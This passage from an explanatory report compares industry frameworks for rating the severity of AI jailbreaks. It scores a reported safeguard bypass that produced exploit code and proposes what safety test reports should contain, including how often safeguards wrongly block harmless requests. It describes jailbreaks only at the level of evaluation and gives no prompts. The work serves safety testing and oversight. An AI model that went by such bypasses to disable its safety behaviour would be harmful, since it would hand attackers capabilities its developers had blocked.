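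The total determines the level, with two exceptions. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Assessors may also raise the level above the calculated one, but never lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a website attack taken from common tutorials is CJS-0.

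In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Tom's Hardware) calls "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft. Its four criteria are almost the same, and each is scored from 0 to 3. Two measure severity, and the other two measure how easily people can find and use the jailbreak. A capability gain of 3 means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December and advised people not to rely on the system in the meantime, so in early December the industry still had no settled standard.

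The table applies the criteria to what is publicly known about Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 in June. The scores are rough judgements, not official ratings.

| Criterion | Public facts | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Three other models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | It revealed several flaws and produced exploit code for one, with no public sign that it worked for other kinds of attack | Low |
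| Ease of weaponisation | The request was reportedly simple, but an attacker would still have had to turn minor flaws into a useful attack | Uncertain |
| Discoverability | Researchers found it within days of release, and the press soon described it | High |

On these facts, the bypass was CJS-0, because a capability gain of zero is enough for that rating. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* similarly described it as "minor" at most, but included the caveat that Techzine knew very little about the details. On 26 June, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

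The result depends almost entirely on the first row, where the evidence comes from Anthropic itself and covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. If the same technique had led Fable 5 to find a harder flaw that no other model could find, the capability gain would no longer be zero, and the high score for discoverability would start to count. One such finding could therefore move the bypass from informational to a rating that officials would have to take seriously.

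CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models across the industry, so that developers don't have to judge their own products. Its four criteria also include depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one message, a long conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. An older score, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, gives 40% of its weight to the share of vendors and models affected and makes no comparison with existing tools. A technique that gets the same help from every company's model would therefore score higher with 0DIN but might score lower with Anthropic, because help adds little if every model already gives it.

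A shared severity scale would have been useful in June, when officials and Anthropic used the word "jailbreak" for problems of very different severity. It would not have settled the dispute, because both industry frameworks rate only jailbreaks that somebody has already found. Governments would also still have to set their risk tolerance by deciding at what severity level they would act.

### What a tester should report

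The people who read a test result will have different tolerances, and the tester usually doesn't know what they are. METR (2025), in a sample safety framework based mainly on the European code of practice, treats risk analysis and risk acceptance as separate steps. The same division makes sense between organisations. Testers can do most of the analysis and leave the developer, the agency and the customer to decide what they accept. For that, a report needs four things:

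- Ability: the best result with safeguards off, together with the tools, computing power and staff time that went into getting it, and whether the model was still improving when the test ended.
- Uplift: the difference the model makes for a stated kind of user, compared with each of several named and dated baselines.
- Safeguard strength: how often a single attempt gets through, how much time and money a skilled team spent on finding a universal jailbreak, and how many harmless requests the safeguards block.
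- Uncertainty: the number of runs and how independent they were, the range of rates compatible with the results, and anything important the test left out, such as human defenders.

If a report states only that a model passed, its readers have to use the tester's risk tolerance. Suppose a tester instead reports 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard, with no successes, and an upper bound of 1% on the safeguard's failure rate. A business that can accept a 5% failure rate can go ahead, while an agency with a limit of 0.1% can use the same result and ask for about 2,700 more attempts.
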